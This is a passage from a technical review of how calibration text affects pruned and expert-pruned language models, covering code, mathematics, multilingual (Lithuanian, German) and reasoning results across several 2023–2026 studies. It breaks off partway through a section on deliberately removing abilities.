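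AIMER outperforms C4-guided REAP on code, which is further evidence that calibrating on web text harms coding ability. But scoring experts without any text can still damage some abilities much more than others. On OLMoE, a small open model, deleting a quarter of the experts with AIMER cut the code score from 18.7 to 1.3 but the multiple-choice score only from 65.3 to 60.0.

### Random removal as a baseline

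Deleting half of ERNIE's experts at random left it with a code score of 11.6, ten times its score after REAP with C4. When only a quarter were deleted, the model scored between 12.6 and 15.4 with the four rankings that used C4, 41.6 with random removal, and between 42.5 and 45.5 with the four other methods that used no text.

So calibrating on C4 seems to have directed the damage toward code, not just failed to prevent it. In a layer with 64 experts, 16 of which work mainly on code, deleting 32 at random would remove about 8 of the 16. Deleting the 32 used least on web text could remove all 16, since the code experts may be mostly idle on it.

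A poor scoring method can't explain the ERNIE result for REAP, because REAP left ERNIE with a code score of 45.7 when given code text for calibration. Frequency, however, is sometimes a poor method even with suitable text. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) always matched the calibration text to the test. When they deleted a quarter of the experts in Mixtral-8x7B, an older model with eight experts per layer, random removal still beat frequency, by 20.2 to 9.0 percent on GSM8K and by 40.3 to 37.5 on MBPP.

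Random removal isn't always the best method. On Qwen3 with a quarter of the experts removed, it scored 55.4 on code, far above frequency and EAN but slightly below REAP's 58.9. With half removed, it ruined every ability, so we can learn little about C4 from its near-zero code score there. On OLMoE, it scored higher than C4-guided REAP, 5.6 to 0.7. Liu and colleagues report scoring each model once per criterion, which suggests they used a single random draw, and another draw could give a different result. The gaps on ERNIE are large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

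### Why did mathematics survive on Qwen3?

Pruning Qwen3 with REAP, using C4 as the calibration text, lowered its competition mathematics score by 1.3 points and its creative writing score by about two-thirds. If abilities survived in proportion to their resemblance to the calibration text, creative writing should have lost less than mathematics, because C4 resembles it more.

The calibration text alone can't explain why mathematics survived, since frequency and REAP used the same C4 sample and left mathematics scores of 0.0 and 84.9. The most natural explanation is that REAP divides by the number of tokens each expert processes. Experts that matter for mathematics may respond to web text rarely but strongly, so an average would keep them and a count would not. The experts that matter for code would then have to respond to web text both rarely and weakly. This explanation fits the formulas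 and the scores, but nobody has checked it by tracing which experts Qwen3 uses for each kind of problem.

The result also seems specific to Qwen3. C4-guided REAP cut the mathematics scores of the other four models by more than half at the pruning levels in Liu and colleagues' main comparison. For example, ERNIE's score fell from 80.4 to 37.3.

Some of the difference between code and mathematics remains when the calibration text matches the task. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues calibrated an earlier version of Qwen3-30B on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems before testing mathematics, and on its own correct programs before testing code.

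| Experts kept, of 128 per layer | MATH-500 with REAP | LiveCodeBench with REAP | MATH-500, random removal | LiveCodeBench, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96.4 | 60.6 | 96.4 | 60.6 |
| 64 | 94.7 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 48 | 91.9 | 38.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With 48 experts left, the model kept 95 percent of its mathematics score but only 63 percent of its code score, even though there was suitable calibration text for each. Code may depend on more experts, or LiveCodeBench may be the harder test, since the intact model fails 40 percent of its problems.

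Some of the code loss came from the ranking rule. REAP scores experts one at a time, so it can keep two that do the same job. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' method, OptEP, searches for the group of experts that best reproduces the layer's original output, and can then adjust the surviving weights to reduce the remaining error. With 48 experts, the adjusted version scored 53.5 on code and 94.4 on mathematics. The better procedure therefore recovered most of the code loss with the same calibration data, though code still lost more than mathematics.

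### How far the removed set changes

In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) compared which experts were deleted with different calibration texts, which shows the text's effect more directly than test scores do. They used MoNE, which scores each expert by multiplying how much the router uses it by how much its output varies. MoNE replaces each deleted expert with a constant, its average output on the calibration text.

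Ali and colleagues chose which experts to delete using two separate samples from Zyda-2, a general training corpus, and again using the training problems of GSM8K. The table shows how much their selection changed with the calibration data when they deleted half the experts.

| Model | New sample of general text | GSM8K instead of general text | Ratio with equal amounts of text |
|---|---|---|---|
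| OLMoE | 6.4% | 34.8% | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4.2% | 29.7% | 5.9 |
| Moonlight | 4.2% | 33.9% | 5.9 |

The general samples contained about 4.1 million tokens each and the GSM8K text at most 1.4 million, which could have exaggerated the effect of changing the subject. Ali and colleagues therefore cut the general samples to the length of the GSM8K text. Changing the subject still altered the set of deleted experts about five to six times as much as resampling did (last column). With a quarter of the experts removed, the ratio ranged from 3.9 to 9.3.

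Two random halves of the experts would differ by 50 percent on average, so switching to GSM8K changed the selection roughly 60 to 70 percent as much as choosing at random would have. Ali and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model uses fewer experts for GSM8K than for general text, and MoNE deletes the idle ones.

Removing a quarter of the experts after calibration on general data cut OLMoE's score on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark from 45.5 to 2.4 percent and Moonlight's from 73.8 to 32.6 percent. With GSM8K calibration data, both models matched or slightly exceeded their original scores. This shows that the experts needed for GSM8K survived, but the result may not extend to other mathematics because the calibration and test problems came from the same collection.

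However, the amount of overlap doesn't reliably predict the damage. When MoNE deleted half the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 86.2 percent of the deleted experts were the same whether calibration used C4 or Zyda-2. Yet the model scored 41.0 percent on MMLU with Zyda-2 and 23.0 percent, about chance, with C4. The constants that replaced the deleted experts also came from different text in the two runs, so the difference in which experts were deleted may not explain the whole gap.

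### Choosing the experts and fitting their replacements

Methods like MoNE use calibration text both to choose which experts to remove and to fit whatever replaces them. Ali and colleagues varied the two uses independently on OLMoE with half its experts removed. They also tried replacing MoNE's constant with a small linear map that estimates the deleted expert's output from its input, or rerouting to the surviving experts, which involves no fitting. The scores are averages over nine multiple-choice tests, on which the original model got 66.76 percent.

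| Replacement | Text that chose the experts | Replacement fitted on general text | Replacement fitted on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | General | 49.09 | 48.12 |
| Constant | GSM8K | 51.74 | 48.93 |
| Linear map | General | 52.54 | 51.03 |
| Linear map | GSM8K | 53.81 | 50.95 |
| Rerouting | General | 51.48 | no fitting |
| Rerouting | GSM8K | 54.00 | no fitting |

Fitting the replacement on GSM8K lowered accuracy in every case, by 1.0 to 2.9 points. Choosing the experts with GSM8K raised accuracy when the fit used general text, by 2.6 points for the constant and 1.3 for the linear map, though the 1.3-point gain could be due to chance. For the constant, the two effects almost cancel. Accuracy was 49.09 with general text for both steps and 48.93 with GSM8K for both, so a comparison that used the same source for both steps would have shown almost no difference.

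Surprisingly, using mathematics problems rather than general text to choose experts gave better results on multiple-choice tests, because a gain on MMLU outweighed a loss on commonsense tests. MMLU scores need some caution, since heavily pruned models can develop a strong preference for one answer letter. A version of Moonlight with half its experts chose "A" on 93 percent of the questions. When Ali and colleagues corrected for such preferences, the score of Moonlight with the linear map rose from 28.7 to 37.7 percent, so part of the apparent loss of knowledge was a bias in answering.

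The crossed comparison covers one model, one pruning level and one GSM8K sample, and it measures only multiple-choice accuracy. For mathematics, rerouting provides the clearest evidence, because the text affects only the choice of experts. OLMoE with half its experts scored 0.7 percent on GSM8K when the experts were selected using general text and 44.3 percent when they were selected using GSM8K text. The original model scored 45.5 percent.

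The replacement also affects how a model fails, and a pass rate near zero can hide the difference. After general calibration with a quarter of the experts removed, OLMoE and Moonlight solved at most 1.2 percent of the MBPP programming problems under any replacement. With constants, none of Moonlight's programs was valid Python. With rerouting, the syntax was mostly valid, but the programs called functions that don't exist.

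### Broad or specific text for a general model

Someone who doesn't know how people will use a model can't match the calibration text to the task. Salim, Wu and colleagues studied this situation in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their method searches for the group of experts that best reproduces each layer's output on the calibration set. They compared three calibration sets: C4, MATH (competition problems) and a private Chinese corpus covering 26 subjects.

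| Calibration text | MathQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.5 | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| MATH | 40.8 | 58.5 | 49.7 |
| C4 | 38.9 | 61.7 | 50.3 |
| Private corpus | 40.5 | 61.1 | 50.8 |

Calibrating on MATH gave the best mathematics score and calibrating on C4 gave the best MMLU score, the usual matching pattern on a small scale. Salim and colleagues conclude that diverse text resembling the model's training data can work as well as or better than text from the task. They also found that larger calibration sets helped little, and that English text worked well for other languages as long as the pruning was moderate.

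These results only weakly support using broad text. Every pruned model outscored the original, which suggests that the pruning did little harm or that the scoring didn't suit the intact model. In either case, there was hardly any loss for the choice of calibration text to shift from one ability to another. The experiment also didn't test programming, the ability that calibration on C4 has most often failed to preserve.

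Poorly chosen calibration data can still damage an ability when pruning is moderate. When Liu and colleagues deleted a quarter of the experts with REAP, the choice hardly mattered for Qwen3, which scored 58.9 on code when calibrated on C4 and 61.7 when calibrated on code. But ERNIE scored only 12.6 with C4, compared with 53.4 with code. A mixture of one part code to three parts C4 gave ERNIE 50.1 on code and slightly better results than C4 alone on writing and multiple choice. For a model with no fixed purpose, broad text seems a reasonable choice if it includes some code, but C4 contains very little.

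## What has to match: language, format or subject

If a model still passes programming tests after calibration on code, it can still write working programs, but its scores don't show which ability the calibration text protected. The code may have preserved the model's ability to work out a solution. Or that ability might have survived calibration on any text, and the code preserved only the model's command of Python's keywords and indentation, without which every program fails.

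Human languages allow a cleaner test, because translation changes nearly everything on the surface of a text and keeps the content.

### Matching the language when pruning single weights

In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama 3 and the multilingual Aya 23 family to 50 percent sparsity with Wanda and SparseGPT. Their calibration text came from web pages in one of seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Russian, Spanish or Swahili. They tested each pruned model across the languages and averaged the results over five runs.

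On both 8-billion-parameter models, calibrating on the test language always gave the lowest perplexity in that language, but it helped factual knowledge much less. The table shows both results for Llama 3 8B under SparseGPT. The fact scores come from MKQA, where the questions are the same in every language and the model has to answer them without a reference text. The scores measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, so higher is better.

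| Test language | Perplexity: original | Same calibration language | Other calibration languages | Facts: original | Same calibration language | Other calibration languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.7 | 19.1 | 29.2–39.8 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 0.0–1.3 |
| English | 10.2 | 14.9 | 15.7–16.5 | 38.6 | 22.4 | 20.3–21.3 |
| German | 10.7 | 13.6 | 16.2–18.1 | 27.0 | 10.3 | 7.6–10.4 |
| Russian | 9.2 | 11.8 | 14.6–16.2 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 6.2–6.8 |
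| Spanish | 12.9 | 16.4 | 18.9–20.8 | 27.4 | 13.2 | 11.2–13.2 |

Calibrating on German text roughly halved the increase in German perplexity, but the model still lost more than 60 percent of its German fact score, and calibrating on Chinese text preserved that score just as well. The calibration language hardly affected how many facts the model retained, except in Arabic, where the original score was already low.

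Other calibration text might have prevented this loss. Random German web pages probably contain few of the facts in MKQA, so they match the test in language but not in subject. The result shows that a model can stay fairly fluent in a language while losing much of the knowledge it could express in it, and perplexity would not reflect most of that loss.

The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. Kurz and colleagues conclude that matching the language doesn't reliably improve task performance, which is true but may understate the benefit. The matching language gave the best score in 58 percent of comparisons on Llama 3 and 46 percent on Aya 23. With seven languages, chance alone would give about 14 percent. Under SparseGPT, the matching language was best or tied for best on HellaSwag in every language tested, on both of the smaller models, although by less than two points. HellaSwag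 involves picking the most likely continuation of a passage, which is close to what perplexity measures, so a benefit from matching should appear there.

The most surprising results on Llama 3 8B probably reflect answer format rather than knowledge. After SparseGPT pruning, the model scored 48.2 percent on English MMLU when calibrated on Russian and only 38.5 when calibrated on English. But the unpruned model scored 31.4, not far above guessing. It also scored 42.1 on the English version of Belebele, a reading-comprehension test with the same questions in every language, against 72.2 on the Spanish version. Llama 3 seems unlikely to read Spanish better than English. More likely, it often failed to answer in the form the scoring expected, and some kinds of pruning happened to fix that. Aya 23's unpruned scores look normal, and its English MMLU score fell from 55.2 to between 47.9 and 49.0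 whichever language Kurz and colleagues used for calibration.

### Looking inside the pruned models

To explain why fluency survived better than knowledge, Kurz and colleagues examined the pruned models at three levels.

Kurz and colleagues ran the Belebele passages through the model in six languages and averaged each layer's output for each language. Because the passages had the same content in every language, differences between the averages identify directions that carry information about the language. They call the part of an output that lies in those directions language-specific, and the rest language-agnostic. Matching the calibration language reduced the damage to the language-specific part, mostly in the early and final layers. Damage to the language-agnostic part was nearly the same for every calibration language.

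This agrees well with the perplexity results, but calling the second part "reasoning and knowledge" is a further inference. Six averages can define only a few directions, while a layer's output in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions. The "language-agnostic" part is therefore almost everything the layer computes, including many features unrelated to reasoning.

The second analysis compared which weights SparseGPT removed. In the first layer, it removed nearly the same weights from the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which tokens to combine, whether it was calibrated on German, English or Chinese. The choices differed more in the weights that produce the attention mechanism's output, where they varied even between samples of the same language. Kurz and colleagues take this as a sign that pruning has difficulty identifying the weights that reasoning needs. Another possibility is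 that many of these weights score about equally, in which case it may not matter much which ones are removed.

The final analysis covered single neurons. A neuron counts as language-specific if it is often active for one language and seldom for the others. Pruning a model on German text greatly changed how often these neurons were active, while neurons active in every language changed little. This seems to conflict with the first analysis, in which matching the calibration language protected only the language-specific part. The explanation may be that a seldom-active neuron adds little to the total error, so SparseGPT can change its behaviour and still roughly preserve the layer's average output for German.

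None of these analyses tests causation. A more direct experiment would restore the weights that supposedly carry reasoning and check whether the model can then answer the questions it got wrong only after compression.

### Losing a language but not the ability to answer

The clearest separation of language from ability comes from expert pruning. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, removed 25 or 50 percent of the experts from four models. They used REAP, which keeps the experts with the strongest average response to the calibration text. They calibrated on English, Lithuanian or an equal mixture of the two, using text from either Wikipedia or Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They tested the 48 resulting models in both languages.

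At 25 percent pruning, calibration on English lowered Belebele accuracy by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. The worst case was Qwen3-30B calibrated on English Europarl. It scored 93.3 percent in English, one point below the original model, but its Lithuanian score fell from 89.9 percent to 22.3 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Belebele's questions are the same in both languages, so the pruned model could evidently still do the reasoning they require, but not when the questions were in Lithuanian. Someone who tested the model only in Lithuanian might well have concluded that pruning had destroyed its reading comprehension, rather than its ability to apply that comprehension to Lithuanian text.

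Calibrating on Lithuanian instead of English raised Lithuanian accuracy by 25.5 points on average across all configurations. English accuracy also rose, by 2.5 points, and did not fall significantly in any configuration. The benefit extended beyond writing Lithuanian, since translation from Lithuanian into English improved by 18.0 points on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Translation from English into Lithuanian improved by 28.2 points.

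The Europarl runs help to show that the language of the calibration text, rather than its subject, protected Lithuanian accuracy. The proceedings exist in both English and Lithuanian, and the calibration sets covered the same debates. Lithuanian needs more tokens per word, so its sets contained only about half as much of the content. Calibrating on Lithuanian still raised Lithuanian accuracy more with Europarl (29.7 points) than with Wikipedia (21.3), whose English and Lithuanian articles differ.

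Rasymas and Kvedaras traced part of the damage to the routers. In the last layers of the original models, the eight most-used experts accounted for 55 to 72 percent of the router's choices for Lithuanian text, but only 19 to 39 percent for English text. Calibration on English removed between one and three of the eight experts most used for Lithuanian per layer, depending on the model. The English and Lithuanian sets of surviving experts still overlapped by 90 to 94 percent at the lower pruning level. The routing patterns could also explain why calibration on Lithuanian text protected English so well. English text is spread over many experts, and Lithuanian text uses a lot of them in the middle layers.

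That account is plausible but incomplete. Across calibration sets, models that lost more of their Lithuanian routing also lost more accuracy (rank correlation 0.72). But Qwen3-30B collapsed even though the experts it lost had handled only slightly more of the Lithuanian routing than of the English routing.

### The exception: two kinds of English

Qwen3-30B also provides an exception to the importance of language. At 25 percent pruning, it scored 67.4 percent in Lithuanian when Rasymas and Kvedaras calibrated it on English Wikipedia, but 22.3 percent when they used English Europarl. This 45-point difference is larger than the average gain from switching to Lithuanian calibration text. Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction, 54.2 against 40.4 percent.

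Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest that the foreign names and other non-English material in English Wikipedia might keep in use a few experts that Lithuanian also needs, but they didn't test this. Wikipedia also covers far more subjects than parliamentary debates do, so its variety of subjects could be the cause instead. Removing the non-English words from the Wikipedia sample and pruning again would help separate the two explanations.

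Chance is a third possibility. Each configuration used one calibration sample, so nobody knows how much the score would vary with another sample of Europarl. This model may be especially unpredictable. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite earlier work in which removing three of its 6,144 experts broke it.

The exception also complicates their finding that the subject of the text hardly matters. The calibration language accounted for 39 percent of the variation in the Belebele gap between English and Lithuanian, and the choice between Wikipedia and Europarl for 1 percent. But those figures average over all other conditions. If the subject matters a great deal when the language is wrong but very little when it's right, its average effect will be small. The choice of English text could therefore matter very much to someone who has no text in the language they need.

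Language mattered far more here than for Kurz and colleagues. One possible reason is that expert pruning can remove a whole route through the network, whereas pruning single weights thins every route. Another is that Lithuanian is scarce in training data, making up 0.17 percent of a recent web crawl, against 42.6 percent for English. Salim and colleagues found that English calibration served other languages well under moderate pruning, but they worked with more common languages. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kurz and colleagues found that Swahili text greatly improved Swahili perplexity but gave some of the worst task scores in other languages, while Lithuanian calibration did no such harm to English comprehension.

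### Worked examples and reasoning chains

Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, asked early on whether the format of the text matters as well as its source. They turned nine sets of test questions into calibration text. In one format, each 2,048-token sequence held a single question without its answer, and padding tokens filled the rest. In another, question-and-answer pairs filled the whole sequence. The last added a chain of reasoning to each answer.

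The table shows results for Llama 2-Chat 7B pruned to 50 percent sparsity with Wanda. MAWPS is a set of arithmetic word problems. In e-SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Calibration text | MAWPS | e-SNLI | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.6 | 60.5 | 45.4 |
| The Pile | 36.4 | 53.8 | 38.2 |
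| GSM8K, one question and padding | 0.6 | 32.9 | 20.5 |
| GSM8K, questions and answers | 34.4 | 54.4 | 38.0 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 35.2 | 50.8 | 37.0 |
| e-SNLI, one question and padding | 6.4 | 34.3 | 27.7 |
| e-SNLI, questions and answers | 26.4 | 55.4 | 36.0 |
| e-SNLI, with reasoning | 24.0 | 55.2 | 36.1 |

Bandari and colleagues report large gains from using worked examples instead of single questions, but the format may have little to do with them, and the comparison mostly seems to show that Wanda needs enough real text. They conclude that worked examples help with every kind of data. However, a school mathematics problem takes up perhaps 60 tokens, so nearly all of each single-question sequence was padding. Even random letters and digits gave a better average (27.8 percent) than single GSM8K questions. When Bandari and colleagues shortened ordinary C4 passages from 2,048 tokens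 to 128 without changing the format, perplexity rose from 8.5 to 29.2.

A fairer comparison is between the worked examples and the Pile, which fills its sequences with ordinary text. Bandari and colleagues showed the pruned models a few solved examples before each test question, so calibration on worked examples resembled the test in layout. On Llama 2-Chat, the worked examples did not do clearly better than the Pile, although they should have if that resemblance mattered much. Averages for the nine sets of worked examples ranged from 36.0 to 38.7 percent, and the Pile's average was 38.2 percent.

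Reasoning chains had small and mixed effects. Including them in the GSM8K text raised scores on all three arithmetic tests by at most two points and lowered the e-SNLI score by 3.6 points. Samples whose answers all had three, four or five steps showed no clear trend. These differences are only slightly larger than the variation between random samples. The model also solved under 6 percent of GSM8K problems before pruning, so that test could hardly show whether the calibration data protected this ability.

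Matching the subject of the calibration text to the task helped more on MAWPS than on e-SNLI. Arithmetic text preserved MAWPS much better than e-SNLI text did, but it preserved e-SNLI almost as well as e-SNLI text. Calibrating on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, gave the highest e-SNLI score, 59.6 percent. SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, gave the best overall average on both models, 0.5 points above the Pile on Llama 2-Chat and 2.2 points above it on the original LLaMA 7B.

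It isn't obvious why calibrating on arithmetic should help a model judge sentences. Perhaps word problems exercise both ordinary language and calculation, while text about sentences exercises only language. If so, arithmetic scores depend on abilities that most prose doesn't exercise, and the e-SNLI score depends mostly on abilities that nearly any English calibration text would protect. A score that survives calibration on its own subject would then be weak evidence that the subject has to match, unless the score also falls after calibration on other text.

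### Text the model writes for itself

All these experiments require someone to choose a corpus. Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, tried to avoid that choice by having the model generate its own calibration text. They gave it only the marker that begins a document and sampled each next token from its predicted probabilities. The idea is that a model's unprompted output roughly reproduces the mixture of text it was trained on, which developers often keep secret.

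Calibration on text generated by the model itself was tested on five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with AWQ, GPTQ, SparseGPT and Wanda. On Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, this text matched or beat both C4 and WikiText in 11 of 12 cases. Phi-2 gained most under SparseGPT, averaging 56.4 percent against 54.3 with C4. Microsoft trained Phi-2 largely on synthetic text, so web pages may be an unusually poor match for its training data. On Llama 3.1 8B, C4 was one point better than the model's own text under SparseGPT, and on Mistral 7B with GPTQ, the model's own text did no better than random tokens.

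The text the models wrote themselves was less varied than web text by most of the measures Williams and colleagues used, but it sometimes worked better, so variety alone can't explain why some calibration text is better. For Phi-2, 16 passages of its own text did as well as 128 from C4. This fits the idea that calibration text works better the more closely it resembles what the model usually processes.

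Calibrating on a model's own unprompted writing still depends on a choice of corpus, the one its developers made when they trained it. An ability that rarely appeared in training will rarely appear in that writing, and 128 passages may miss it. Williams and colleagues also steered three multilingual models towards English by restricting the first word of each passage, because their tests and comparison texts were in English. Given what English calibration did to Lithuanian, that small restriction might be a problem for a multilingual user. Their average covers ten English tests, none of them on programming or mathematics, so it can't show whether unprompted text protects those abilities. Xu and colleagues' results with a similar method suggest that it only partly does.

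### Applying this to code

The Lithuanian experiment worked because the test questions changed in language but not in content. A similar test for code would calibrate a model on Python, then have it solve the same problems in Python, in a very different programming language and in plain English. If the Python text protected problem-solving, all three scores should be higher than after calibration on web text. If it protected only the handling of Python syntax, the other two scores should barely change.

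The code results so far can't show whether calibration data has to match the test in language, format or subject, because HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions all test Python. Xu and colleagues' held-out mathematics tests are more informative, because calibration on GSM8K also protected scores on differently worded problems. It is therefore unlikely that the calibration data preserved only the ability to answer questions written in GSM8K's style, although all the problems were in English and used ordinary arithmetic.

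There is some indirect evidence that code scores depend on more than whether the calibration data looks like code. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, calibrating with MetaMath preserved far more code ability than calibrating with C4. Worked mathematics looks little like Python, so it probably protected something that math and coding problems both need. The balanced mixture, which includes code, preserved even more code ability, which could be due to the surface form of the code, the problem-solving in it, or both.

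A compressed model's wrong answers can help show whether it lost a language, a format or a subject. Moonlight's valid but useless programs suggest that it kept Python's grammar but lost much of its ability to use the language. The pruned models that invented Lithuanian words had a different problem, since they could still answer the same questions in English.

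## Claims of separable abilities based on compressed models

Researchers have used damaged language models as evidence about how abilities are organised inside them. Some pruned a model for other reasons and noticed that it lost some abilities more than others, while others tried to remove one particular ability. Both groups usually used some text to guide the damage. The strength of their claims depends on whether they tried different text, and on whether they had evidence that didn't involve the text.

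### Recalling facts and using the prompt

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared the ability to recall facts learned in training with the ability to use information in the prompt, known as in-context learning. They pruned four OPT and LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion parameters with SparseGPT and looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5 percent of the original score. They repeated the main tests with Wanda, and on two versions of EleutherAI's Pythia-12B.

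| Test | What the prompt supplies | Limit with SparseGPT | Limit with Wanda | Limit on Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | The question only | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| WebQuestions | The question only | 40% | | |
| TriviaQA, short passages | A passage containing the answer | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| NaturalQuestions | A passage containing the answer | 60% | | |
| DisentQA | A passage with a made-up answer, which the model must give | 70% | | |
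| Linear classification | 32 labelled lists of numbers and a new list to label | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Jin and colleagues concluded that moderate pruning harms fact recall, while in-context learning survives the removal of 60 to 70 percent of the weights.

Jin and colleagues don't name the calibration source for these results. In the version published in 2024, they write only that the data were "randomly drawn from the training dataset". They used Frantar and Alistarh's code, so the text was probably C4, which they name as the source for a smaller check with another pruning method. They don't appear to have compared calibration sources.

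C4 could well favour the use of context over factual recall in this comparison. Nearly every long passage exercises the use of context, because later sentences depend on earlier ones, but 128 passages can contain only a tiny share of the facts in TriviaQA. A different source might not have helped much, though, since no sample of that size could cover those facts. When Kurz and colleagues matched the calibration language to the test language, factual knowledge improved little. The exact limits are less certain than the order in which the two abilities decline. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, replacing C4 with a balanced mixture raised total retention by 4.6 points at 30 percent sparsity, about as much as the loss that defines a limit here.

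The best reason to take the claim seriously is a comparison of models that were not pruned. Meta trained the OPT models separately, in several sizes, on the same amount of text. Jin and colleagues found that moving from the 30-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one reduced accuracy by more than 5 percent on questions without a passage. On questions with a passage, the 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5 percent of the largest model's accuracy. Calibration data cannot explain this difference, so recalling many facts seems to need more parameters than reading an answer from the prompt.

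This comparison doesn't confirm the 30 percent limit, though Jin and colleagues write as if it did. The 13-billion model is 57 percent smaller than the 30-billion one, and they tested no sizes in between. The comparison also doesn't show that facts and in-context learning use different weights. A small model could know fewer facts while using all its weights for both. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the parameters needed for facts grow with the number of facts, whereas one general mechanism may serve many in-context tasks. That would explain the results even if the network had no separate parts for the two abilities.

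Jin and colleagues also checked whether the in-context tasks were too easy to fail. When they lengthened the lists of numbers from four to eight, the models tolerated 80 percent sparsity instead of 60. The models probably tolerated more pruning on the harder task because the original models already scored closer to chance on it, so they had less accuracy to lose. With 16 numbers, the original models were near chance, and Jin and colleagues drew no conclusion.

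The same problem affects the main comparison. A model that scores 70 percent on a choice between two labels is only 20 points better than guessing. It can lose 3.5 of those points, more than a sixth of its advantage over guessing, and stay within the 5 percent margin. On TriviaQA, where guesses are almost never right, the margin allows a model to lose only about a twentieth of that advantage.

DisentQA has a different flaw. The model must ignore what it learned in training and repeat a false answer from the passage, so forgetting the true answer could help. OPT-30B improved by 9.7 percent on this test after pruning. High scores on DisentQA may therefore partly reflect the loss of facts, rather than a second ability that survived pruning.

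The fairest remaining comparison is between questions with and without a truthful passage. Guessing doesn't help with either, and the gap on TriviaQA appears with both pruning methods and on Pythia. But the gap is only 10 to 20 points of sparsity, much smaller than the headline contrast, and the version with passages uses only the 881 questions whose passages were short enough.

Jin and colleagues make the stronger claim that a "remarkably small set of weights" is responsible for in-context learning. At 60 percent sparsity, LLaMA-33B still has about 13 billion non-zero weights, which SparseGPT has adjusted to compensate for the removed ones. In-context learning could therefore survive pruning even if it also relied on the removed weights in the original model.

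They tried to locate the two abilities by pruning only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers of LLaMA-13B. Removing 60 percent of the feed-forward weights lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 14 percent more than removing 60 percent of the attention weights, but the two had about the same effect on linear classification. This might mean that feed-forward layers store facts, but those layers hold roughly twice as many weights as the attention layers, so pruning the same percentage removes about twice as many weights. Removing equal numbers of weights would have been a fairer test.

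### Picking an answer without producing it

Later work on other languages suggests that compression harms a model's ability to use a passage more than these results imply. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda, calibrating on 128 passages of C4. They tested the model on TyDiQA, a multilingual question set, and included a passage in the question's language in every prompt. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English, roughly as Jin and colleagues' results would predict, but by 21.3 points in Swahili.

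Wen and colleagues mainly wanted to know what kind of failure this was. They took the questions that the original model answered correctly both by writing the answer and by picking it from four options. They then measured the share that the pruned model could still answer by picking but no longer by writing. This share was 39 percent in Swahili, 12 percent in English and 50 percent in Bengali. Two other models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, showed the same kind of loss.

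C4 is English, so the calibration language may explain the difference between Swahili and English. In a related test, Wen and colleagues pruned the model again using a balanced set of Wikipedia passages in nine languages. Accuracy improved both when the model wrote its answers and when it picked them, but the average gap between the two formats barely changed, from 43.8 to 43.6 points. They concluded that better calibration doesn't close the gap.

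That average can't settle the question about languages, because Wen and colleagues give only the mean gap under balanced calibration and don't report the 39 and 12 percent figures again. They do say that calibrating on each language separately recovered much of the lost accuracy in written answers, which suggests that English calibration caused a good part of the Swahili loss. But some of the improvement might come from the switch to Wikipedia, which is also the source of TyDiQA's passages.

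The gap also has a problem as a measure of pruning damage. Elsewhere, Wen and colleagues report that the original model scored 90.0 percent when picking answers and 46.9 percent when writing them, a difference of 43.1 points before pruning. Although those figures may come from slightly different sets of questions, most of the 43.6-point gap evidently does not come from pruning, and a change in the part that does could be hard to see.

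Recognising an answer and producing it could depend on the same signal, so these results don't show that the two are separate abilities. To pick an answer, the model only has to score it above three alternatives, but to write it, the model must rank the right first token above every other token in a vocabulary of about 152,000. A small amount of noise could therefore prevent the model from writing an answer that it can still pick. Wen and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation well. On questions where the pruned model could pick the answer but not write it, the correct first token had a median rank of 3.5, so only two or three tokens typically ranked above it.

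Adding one solved example to the prompt shrank the loss in written Swahili answers from 23.5 points to 5.5, so the ability was probably not missing. The example may have shown the model what sort of answer to give, or which language to use, since the instructions were in English throughout.

Another piece of Wen and colleagues' evidence is weaker. When the pruned model failed a question, ten randomly sampled answers included the correct one 31.4 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for the original model's failures. They take this as a sign that pruning creates an unusually recoverable kind of error. But the pruned model's failures include many questions that the original could answer, and those are presumably easier, so they would be more recoverable whatever caused the failure.

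Wen and colleagues describe the answers as demoted rather than erased. This seems right about the output, at least in the larger models, but in the smaller Qwen3 models, picking answers suffered at least as much as writing them. Every passage contained the answer, so the tests can't show whether the pruned model kept any knowledge stored in its weights. They would have to repeat the comparison without passages to find out.

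### Removing an ability on purpose

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, pruned models in order to make them worse at one thing. Their method uses two samples of text, one for the ability to remove and one for everything to keep. It gives each neuron the score

I(forget) / (I(retain) + ε)

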